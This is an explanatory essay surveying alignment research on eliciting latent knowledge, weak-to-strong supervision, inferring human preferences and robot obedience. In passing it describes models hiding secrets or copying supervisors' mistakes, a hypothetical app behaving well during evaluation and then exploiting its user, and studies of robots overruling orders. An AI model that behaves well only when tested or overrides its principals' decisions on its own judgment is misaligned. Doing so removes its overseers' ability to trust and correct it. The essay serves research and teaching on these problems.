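They prepared 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. Every question had a correct label and another produced by a faulty rule. They then trained eight language models on each set separately, making 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct label when the prompt contained the name Alice and the faulty rule's label when it contained the name Bob.

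Bob is in effect a principal whose mistakes are systematic and entirely predictable, and his name is the model's cue for when they will occur. He thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he places Sydney in the north and New York in the south. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 23 + 45 = 78.

Mallen and colleagues used probes to look for the right answers. A probe is a simple formula that estimates whether a statement is true from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. They fitted the probes using only prompts with Alice's name. In the hardest test, they fitted them on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

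When Alice's name is in the prompt, the answer the model is about to give matches the truth. A probe that fits her questions could therefore be detecting either one, just as perfect labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. Testing the probe on Bob's questions, where the two can differ, shows which one it detects.

The probes mostly distinguished true statements from false ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe rates a true statement above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. On Bob's hardest questions, probes that had learned to follow his answers scored 0.53 on average, while probes fitted with correct labels to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed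 89%. Results were better for the more capable models in the study.

Within a single model, a probe could follow either the truth or Bob's wrong answers, depending on which layer it read. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the probes were most reliable in the middle ones. Some probes followed Bob in later layers, which are closer to the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer in which a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's questions as in any other layer.

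They also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probes' usual outputs across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual cases. The best versions scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. In the SmartVault, such a warning might be enough for the owners to reject a plan, even if they still didn't know where the diamond was.

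This is good evidence that a model can learn to reproduce a principal's mistakes without losing the correct answers. But half of the models' task was to answer correctly for Alice, which gave them an unusually strong incentive to retain those answers. A model trained only on Bob's answers might have retained fewer of them. Some of the prompts are also about what the named person thinks, such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern Hemisphere?", to which "yes" is an accurate reply. And the models barely learned some of Bob's rules, such as treating the largest city in a region as its capital, so there was little to test in those sets.

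The questions also involve only familiar ideas, such as cities, sums and product reviews, which are common in the human text that language models are trained on. Christiano and colleagues expect the hard cases to be those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internal state. In those cases, a simple probe might fail to find the concept, and a more powerful one could learn to simulate people.

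### Models with secrets

Later experiments test other ways of extracting what a model knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers could recover the word both by studying the model's outputs and by examining its internal computation. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this to three families of models with different kinds of secret, such as the user's gender. Both kinds of method again helped an auditor discover the secrets.

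*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the probe with a second persona, which developers train inside the model to reveal what the model knows. The persona can draw directly on the model's computation and explain itself in words. But it is still a kind of reporter, so if its training covers only questions that people can check, a persona that translates the model's knowledge and one that simulates a human's answers would again do equally well. The quirky models have become a standard test, and *MechELK* (2026) uses them, along with TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, to evaluate a newer method of reading answers from a model's internals.

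A Taboo model has learned to avoid saying a particular word, whereas a human simulator has learned to say what people would believe, so it hides the truth only when people are wrong. The quirky models are closer to a human simulator because they reproduce someone's mistakes. In all of these experiments, though, the researchers knew the right answers and could check whether a method had found them. The SmartVault's owners could not do this after someone had tampered with the camera.

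## Is the principal's level a ceiling?

An agent that learns to match its principal can become more accurate than the principal, as most of Goldberg's formulas and some of the chess networks did. A human simulator also matches its principal, but it will never report a theft that people would miss. The ceiling is the highest true accuracy one can expect from training on an agreement score. It depends on what kinds of mistakes the principal makes and how the agent turns what it has learned into answers.

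### Three ceilings

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 X-rays for broken bones, and a more detailed scan later shows which bones were really broken.

- On 70 ordinary X-rays she is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are random slips.
- Ten show children's unbroken bones, and she mistakes the normal growth plate for a break every time.
- The other 20 are so faint that she is guessing. She says "broken" half the time, whatever the truth.

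On average she gets 63 + 0 + 10 = 73 right. An AI then learns to match her readings, and it can tell which kind of X-ray it is looking at.

The lowest ceiling is her average accuracy. An AI that draws each answer at random from her distribution of answers gets 73 right on average, just as she does.

The accuracy of her most likely answers is a higher ceiling than her own accuracy. An AI that always gives her most likely answer gets all 70 ordinary X-rays right and all ten children's X-rays wrong. She has no most likely answer on the faint X-rays, so if the AI guesses on those too, it gets ten of them right, for a total of 80.

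The AI's accuracy also has a ceiling on the 30 X-rays she can't read reliably. On the children's X-rays, every correct answer fails to match hers. On the faint ones, any answer has a 50% chance of matching hers, so an AI that can see the breaks can report them without matching her less often. It would get 20 of the 30 right, and 90 of all 100.

| Policy | Correct answers | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
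| Draw from her distribution | 73 | 77.4 |
| Her likeliest answer, guessing on the faint X-rays | 80 | 83 |
| Her likeliest answer, right on all the faint X-rays | 90 | 83 |
| Her likeliest answer, wrong on all the faint X-rays | 70 | 83 |
| Tell the truth | 100 | 73 |

The three policies with 83 matches tie for the most agreement, although their accuracy ranges from 70% to 90%. Her answers on the faint X-rays contain no information about the truth, so the AI can get those right only by using something it learned elsewhere. For example, it might learn what a break looks like from the ordinary X-rays and recognise fainter breaks than she can.

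For any yes/no question, let r be the probability that the principal answers correctly, given what the agent can observe. The average ceiling is the mean of r over all questions. The modal ceiling is the share of questions on which r is above one half, plus the share on which r is exactly one half and the agent is right. If the AI could foresee the radiologist's every slip and guess, r would always be 0 or 1, and the AI would match the radiologist on all 100 X-rays and get exactly 73 right.

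### What an agreement rate reveals

A hospital that knew only how often the AI matched the radiologist couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than her. Let A be the principal's accuracy and g the rate of agreement. Let c be the share of questions that are correct disagreements, and w the share on which the principal is right and the agent is wrong. Then

agent's accuracy = A + c − w

Since c + w can't be more than 1 − g, the agent's accuracy is within 1 − g of the principal's. If the two always agree, c and w are both zero and their accuracy is the same. If they agree 90% of the time and the principal is 80% accurate, the agent could be anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate. The agent is more accurate than the principal only if c is larger than w.

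An agent that agrees with its principal more often than the principal is right must share some of the principal's mistakes. The two can agree on the right answer only when the principal gives it, so if their agreement rate g is higher than the principal's accuracy A, they share mistakes on at least g − A of the questions. For example, an AI that matches the radiologist on 83 X-rays, when she is right on 73, must share at least ten of her mistakes.

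These limits matter for TASTE, whose answer key is the preferences of experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to judge 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 alone and 60 minutes to discuss it in pairs, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the post by Baig and colleagues thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The test uses only pairs of proposals that a researcher was strongly confident about and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

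Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. They also give a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Neither figure measures how often the labels are right about which proposal is better. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 77% agreement would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share misconceptions, they could agree just as often and be right less often.

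Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels. If the labels are right 80% of the time, it can have correctly disagreed on at most 20% of the pairs, so at least half of its disagreements were mistakes. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so it could be as accurate as the labels. A model that agreed with 95% of the labels would be repeating the researchers' mistakes on at least 15% of the pairs.

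The other models scored lower, and none was far enough from 50% to rule out guessing. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs that could be chance. These models may have poor judgment about research, or good judgment that differs from the researchers', and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

At least some of the disagreements arose because the models used the wrong criterion, not because they had noticed something the researchers had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question, but under the rubric, the researchers were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered it. The models saw the same rubric, yet when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it 42% of the time. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage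 points.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) studies disagreement on a larger scale by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers by human research communities. The AI proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The AI systems might have found good directions that people had overlooked, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing whether people or AI had written them. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the lowest ratings. This suggests that they were weaker, although the reviewers may share the preferences of the communities whose papers set the standard.

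### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Researchers can test whether an agent has surpassed its principal if they know the right answers and keep them out of the agent's training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, they replaced the people with a small model (the supervisor, or principal) and had it supervise a larger one (the student, or agent).

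They first trained the supervisor on correct answers to some of the questions. It then answered new questions, mistakes included, and the student trained on those answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. They measured the student's success by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

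If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be 60% accurate and would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin varied widely.

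| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

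The students learned these tasks partly by drawing on abilities they already had. A large language model can recognize, to some extent, whether one sentence implies another before anyone trains it to do so. The supervisor's labels mainly have to identify the task, and imperfect labels can be good enough for that.

The poor result on chatbot replies is a concern because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. This is also the task in which the "correct" labels are human preferences, so even the comparison model was learning to agree with people.

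A model that succeeds on average may still fail on the questions that are too hard for the principal. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved overall, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse. By contrast, large models trained only on easy language questions often did well on harder ones.

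### How much the students copied

The supervisor is a program whose answers depend only on the question, so a student that has learned enough about it can predict all its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that ordinary training with unlimited data would make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and do no better than it. Their students beat the supervisors because the students hadn't reached the policy with the highest agreement score.

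Some students were moving towards the supervisor's level. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy on the chatbot replies rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on fresh questions gained only about a third as much.

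The agreement rates also show copying. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students shared some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to fit the errors of other, smaller models when training data is limited. This fits the requirement that an agent must be able to recognise when its principal will be wrong. The large students probably knew more about the subject but had little experience of how a much smaller model goes wrong.

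A student can also copy mistakes without losing what it knows. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train probes on the large models' activations, and the probes were 72% accurate on average. After the models had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, new probes were 78% accurate, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations.

### Rewarding the student's own opinion

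To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it.

In simplified form, let r be the probability that the student assigns to "yes", and let λ be the weight on its own opinion. The student compares r with two targets, the supervisor's label and its own current answer rounded to yes or no. If the supervisor says no and the student leans towards yes, the combined penalty is

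−(1 − λ) log(1 − r) − λ log r

This is smallest when r = λ. The student does best to adopt the supervisor's answer if λ is 0, and to keep answering yes if λ is above one half. In practice the student learns from many examples at once, so the supervisor's labels can still change its answer by changing what it learns about the task.

On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases it matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

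The confidence loss doesn't contradict the argument about agreement scores, because the reward no longer depends only on agreement with the principal. It also carries a risk, since it makes the student more confident in its own mistakes as well as its insights. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It works best when the student already has a much better idea of the answers than the principal does, and the principal may not be able to tell whether that is the case.

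Another method, called bootstrapping, uses a chain of models in which each supervises a slightly larger one, starting with the weakest. This helped with chess puzzles, where students did badly only when they were much larger than their supervisors. It helped little with language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues think a human principal's mistakes will probably be easier to copy than a small model's. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current ones do. A model trained on human labels might then just reproduce human judgments, so the original experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be.

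They tested this concern with artificial supervisors, each of which had only some of a mid-sized language model's activations on a set of science questions. The student had all of the activations, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. It improved very little on the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

Next they kept the supervisors' accuracy the same but made the mistakes random, by taking the correct answers and flipping some of them. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the answers of one of the predictable supervisors, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because training had removed the random flips but kept the predictable mistakes.

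In another test, all the mistakes were on the longest questions. The student learned to copy these mistakes much faster than it learned a real model's mistakes. Knowing that a principal is right 80% of the time is therefore little help in predicting what its student will learn.

Burns and colleagues mention another reason their results may be too optimistic. The large models had read a great deal of human writing, probably including questions much like those in the tests. A future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out because nobody has written it down. They checked this with image models that had trained on unlabeled pictures. The supervisor, an older program called AlexNet, identified 56.6% of the images correctly. The student reached 64.2% when it trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it trained on correct ones. It recovered about 42% of the gap, so students can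 also bring out knowledge that they never saw people express.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Under certain conditions, the amount by which a student fails to match its supervisor tells us how much better it has become. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call the remaining difference between student and supervisor the misfit. Measuring every difference as an average squared error, they show that

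student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose an examiner gives every essay half a mark too many, then adds a mark for neat handwriting and takes one off for untidy handwriting. Half the essays are neat, and handwriting is unrelated to quality. Her marks are too high by 1.5 on neat essays and too low by 0.5 on untidy ones, so her average squared error is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25.

A student model learns from her marks but reads only typed transcripts. It matches her marks most closely by giving every essay half a mark too many. It still differs from her by one mark on each essay, so the misfit is 1. Its squared error is 0.25, which is lower than hers by exactly the misfit, because the extra half mark is the only one of her two mistakes it could copy.

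The proof treats each way of marking the essays as a point, and the average squared difference between two ways as the squared distance between their points. Training picks the point nearest to the supervisor from all those the student can reach. If the truth is also within the student's reach, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

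This requires several assumptions:

- The score is squared error.
- The student can express any mixture of two policies that it can express separately. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network.
- The student can express the truth.
- Training finds the closest possible match to the supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues also prove that the inequality holds, with some extra error, when the student can only come close to the truth and learns from a limited number of examples. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the improvement was close to the misfit.

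The assumption that the student can express the truth is essential. Suppose the examiner ignores handwriting, but correctly adds a mark for a good diagram and takes one off for a bad one. The transcripts leave out the diagrams. Her only mistake is the extra half mark, so her squared error is 0.25. The misfit between her and the student is 1 again, but the student's squared error is 1.25, which this time is worse than hers.

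The theorem also gives no reason to expect improvement from a student that can copy its principal perfectly. If the student could see the handwriting, its misfit would be zero and its error would be the same as hers. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a student that understands the subject but can't fully reproduce its principal's mistakes.

### What the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai (2026), develops this distinction between mistakes that a student can and can't express. It shows that a supervisor's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how good its student will be. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest mistakes are the kind the student can copy. A developer who chose the most accurate supervisor might therefore get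 a worse student.

They also prove that comparing answers, however many, cannot always detect this. In one pair of imaginary worlds, each supervisor and student answers every question the same way in both worlds, but the truth differs. A student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Only correct answers can distinguish the two worlds. A developer may not need many, because the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the student's size.

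Supervisors can also teach students something useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models on 15 language tasks. They used the confidence loss and tested 12 combinations of supervisor and student. These were the average results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
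| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Right whenever either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The students started out less accurate than their supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, but ended up more accurate. They correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since most questions had two possible answers, but Goel and colleagues conclude that students learn from their supervisors as well as drawing on what they already know. The accuracy of a student trained on correct labels is therefore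 not a strict upper limit either.

Students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. On yes/no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of them (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also takes the models' confidence into account.

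The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. They haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. If it does, developers who use AI models to supervise other AI models have a growing problem, because among 130 models, the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

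### Longer training and more labels

Several studies from 2026 explain why students improve at first and then stop. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified model of learning a difficult concept. In their model, a student can improve on its supervisor if it starts close enough to the truth, but a student that starts from random settings fails to learn the concept even from correct labels. They argue that pre-training, a language model's initial training on a large body of text, brings the student close enough.

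If d is the student's distance from the truth, they show that the supervisor's labels pull it towards the truth with a strength of at least

μd² − φd

where φ measures the supervisor's bias and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull. This is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. Closer than that, the supervisor's bias may cancel the pull, so the student can stop improving before it reaches the truth. A less biased supervisor lets it get closer. In experiments with hundreds of partly trained versions of two open families of models, Pythia and OLMo, weak-to-strong gains appeared quite suddenly during pre-training.

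More labels from the same supervisor can make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this for linear models in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student has the same capacity as its supervisor and trains until it fits the labels completely. It can do better than the supervisor with a moderate number of labels, but it learns too little from too few and picks up the supervisor's mistakes from too many. If the student has much larger capacity, more labels help again in some cases.

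Language models may show the same pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding more labels from a weaker model eventually erased the student's advantage.

Some of what the student leaves out is noise from the supervisor's own training. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that a student in a linear model can filter out this noise and recover something closer to what the supervisor would have learned under ideal conditions. Any mistakes the supervisor would still make under those conditions remain.

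### Which ceiling applies

The radiologist's AI can be in any of these situations:

| What the AI can do | Limit on its accuracy |
|---|---|
| It foresees every answer she will give, including slips and guesses | 73% |
| It foresees only how likely each answer is, and draws from that distribution | 73% on average |
| It gives her likeliest answer and guesses when she does | 80% on average |
| It gives her likeliest answer and can read the faint X-rays itself | 90% |
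| It can read every X-ray but hasn't learned that growth plates mislead her | 100% |

Her accuracy is a strict ceiling only in the first case, where the AI matches her completely. If the AI draws its answers from her distribution, it may do a little better or worse than her on a particular set of X-rays, but not on average. To beat even her most likely answers, the AI needs knowledge that her labels didn't provide.

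Most of the students in the weak-to-strong experiments were between the last case and imitation. They knew more than their supervisors and had learned some, but not all, of the supervisors' mistakes. Training for longer, or on more labels, can move a student towards imitation.

Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the AI's accuracy. If it has been guessing on the faint X-rays and learns to read them, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If it can already read every X-ray and then learns that growth plates mislead the radiologist, giving the answers she is most likely to give lowers its accuracy from 100% to 90%.

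## Telling a principal's mistakes from its aims

How often an agent makes the choices its principal would make is poor evidence that it shares the principal's aims, because an agent that only predicts those choices can agree even more often than one that shares the aims. People often rely on this evidence anyway, because they have no test for what a person wants that is comparable to the detailed scan that can show which of a radiologist's readings were wrong.

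### Two navigation apps

Suppose Ruth drives to work 200 days a year and wants to arrive as early as possible. She can take the motorway or a back road. From Monday to Thursday she always picks the faster one. On the 40 Fridays she takes the motorway, not realising that weekend traffic makes it 15 minutes slower.

Ruth tries two navigation apps, each of which picks a road every morning without influencing her choice. One picks the faster road, and the other picks the road she is most likely to take.

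From Monday to Thursday, the apps make identical choices. On Fridays, when Ruth wrongly takes the motorway, the app that predicts her picks it too, and the app that shares her aim picks the back road. The predicting app therefore agrees with her on all 200 days and the other on only 160, and its entire lead comes from the days when she is wrong. The app that shares her aim would save her ten hours a year if she followed it, but it gets a lower agreement score.

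Suppose Ruth's brother, who knows the traffic figures, initially thinks an app is equally likely to be either kind, then sees its record. He learns nothing from the 160 days when Ruth was right, because both kinds would have agreed with her. He learns more from Fridays. If an app that shares her aim misjudges the traffic on 10% of Fridays, each Friday match multiplies by ten the odds that this app is only predicting her. After two such matches, the odds are 100 to 1.

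So if an agent always agrees with its principal, that can be evidence that it doesn't share the principal's aims. This applies only if the agent could have known when the principal was mistaken, since an app with no better traffic data than Ruth's might share her aim and still agree with her every time. Ruth would draw the wrong conclusion, because she thinks the motorway is faster on Fridays and would think the app was mistaken if it recommended the back road.

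An agent with aims of its own could also build a perfect record. Suppose an app's maker earns a commission from a motorway café. The app could copy Ruth's choices while she is comparing apps, then start sending her past the café once she relies on the app. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as AI systems grow more capable, because systems with other goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that if a model can pick up signs of evaluation, a limited set of tests may not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests.

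### Mistake or preference?

Ruth might ask for an app that does what she wants without repeating her mistakes, but her choices alone don't show which of them are mistakes. Perhaps she takes the motorway on Fridays because she likes the coffee at the services, in which case the back road would be the wrong suggestion. All 200 choices fit this explanation and a mistake equally well, and so would another ten years of them.

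An AI that mistakes a person's error for her aim can act against her interests. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. But an AI that attributed her behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

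Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity goes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into choices. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, is then

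π = p(R)

An observer who knows a principal's policy π completely still has to work out its planner p and its reward function R. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because a planner can output π for every reward function.

Here are five of the explanations that fit Ruth's choices:

| What Ruth wants | How she pursues it | What an app serving that goal should pick |
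|---|---|---|
| To arrive early | Sensibly, but she misjudges Friday traffic | The faster road every day |
| To take exactly the roads she takes | Perfectly | The road she would take |
| Nothing | She follows a routine that has nothing to do with her wants | Either road |
| To avoid the roads she takes | She always does the opposite of what she wants | The road she wouldn't take |
| To arrive late | She chooses as if she wanted to arrive early, and misjudges Friday traffic | The slower road every day |

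Some of these are absurd, but no record of her choices can rule them out. If every goal is possible, no app can be safe either. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on an earlier theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one. An app that tossed a coin each morning would lose that much on average, whether Ruth wanted to arrive early or late.

Economists who estimate people's preferences from their choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial method that always works on paper, setting the value of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These values fit the behaviour perfectly and make it optimal, but they differ from the true ones. Using them amounts to claiming that Ruth wants to take the roads she takes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*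 (2026) applies the point to chatbots. Many different rewards fit the same human comparisons between replies, so training on those comparisons can produce a useful chatbot without showing what is good for people.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this principle fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

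Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour must produce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The explanation that she wants to take exactly the roads she takes needs that program plus a few lines. Those lines give a value of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest value. The explanations that she follows a routine and that she wants to avoid her own choices are about as short, so all three are among the simplest. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational."

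The explanation people would believe is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. One well-known experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A detailed account of Ruth's goals and biases would be long, but so would any program that reproduces her behaviour, since her biases affect what she does. The shortest such program might work by representing her goals and biases, in which case the believable explanation would be nearly as simple as the absurd ones.

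Even then, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish wanting to arrive early from wanting to arrive late, because turning one explanation into the other takes only two minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse the planner. A mild assumption, such as that people usually act in their own interests, would rule out the reversed version. It wouldn't settle whether Ruth goes for the coffee, and most real disputes about what someone wants are more like that one.

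The way a person reaches a choice may reveal more than the choice itself. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a hypothetical poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls, and either of two opposite goals could explain why. If she wants to win money, she may have calculated that her cards are probably better than his. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens.

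If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it based the decision on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but they would first have to know which parts of the program represented each. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same difficulty for AI models and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Tests of behaviour depend on assumptions about what a goal is, and tests of a model's internals on assumptions about what its internal states mean. A test can still be useful if its assumptions are good. The probes that found correct answers in the "quirky" models worked because the researchers had questions with known answers.

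### Doing better than the person

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. He considers it wide open despite the unlimited data.

With such a table, an AI could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it knows which choices to change. "The error model isn't an afterthought," Christiano writes. "It's the main affair." The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Ruth would also predict her mistake of taking the motorway on Fridays.

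Goldberg's formulas and the chess networks outperformed their principals without anyone describing the principals' mistakes, but they still relied on a simple model of error. Picking the most likely move assumes that a player's usual choice is a good one. That assumption fails for Ruth on Fridays, when she usually takes the wrong road.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects there may be no clear answer to what a perfect version of a person would do, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added.

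### When a robot should disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that starts with a good model of its principal's mistakes, then one whose model is wrong.

In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and cost. She and the robot both try to maximize this value, but only she knows the weights. The robot can learn about them from her orders.

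The person is "noisily rational": she orders each action with a probability proportional to

exp(value of the action / β)

When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action. As β grows, her orders become more random.

Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 1. She orders the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A robot that always obeys therefore takes the worse action 27% of the time. A robot that has learned her weights from earlier orders can take the better action every time, which gains her an average of 0.27 per round. Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage.

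"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, its best policy never does worse on average than obedience, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns what she wants, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

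This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because the robot starts with a correct model of the person's mistakes. They are random slips, and she is less likely to make serious ones. Ruth repeats the same mistake, so a robot that expected only random slips would see her take the motorway 40 Fridays in a row and conclude that she values something about it.

Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong model. Being wrong about β can be harmless. If the robot simply uses the weights that make her past orders most probable, an error in β multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves its choices unchanged. (A robot that also relies on prior beliefs about the weights may choose differently.)

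Leaving out something Ruth cares about is more serious than including something she doesn't. Suppose she really does go for the coffee, but her self-driving car considers only time and fuel. It may treat her Friday orders as mistakes and overrule them. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

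A robot can check whether its model of a person is missing features by obeying for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it ever received. With a good model, it nearly always would have. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" until they have better models of people.

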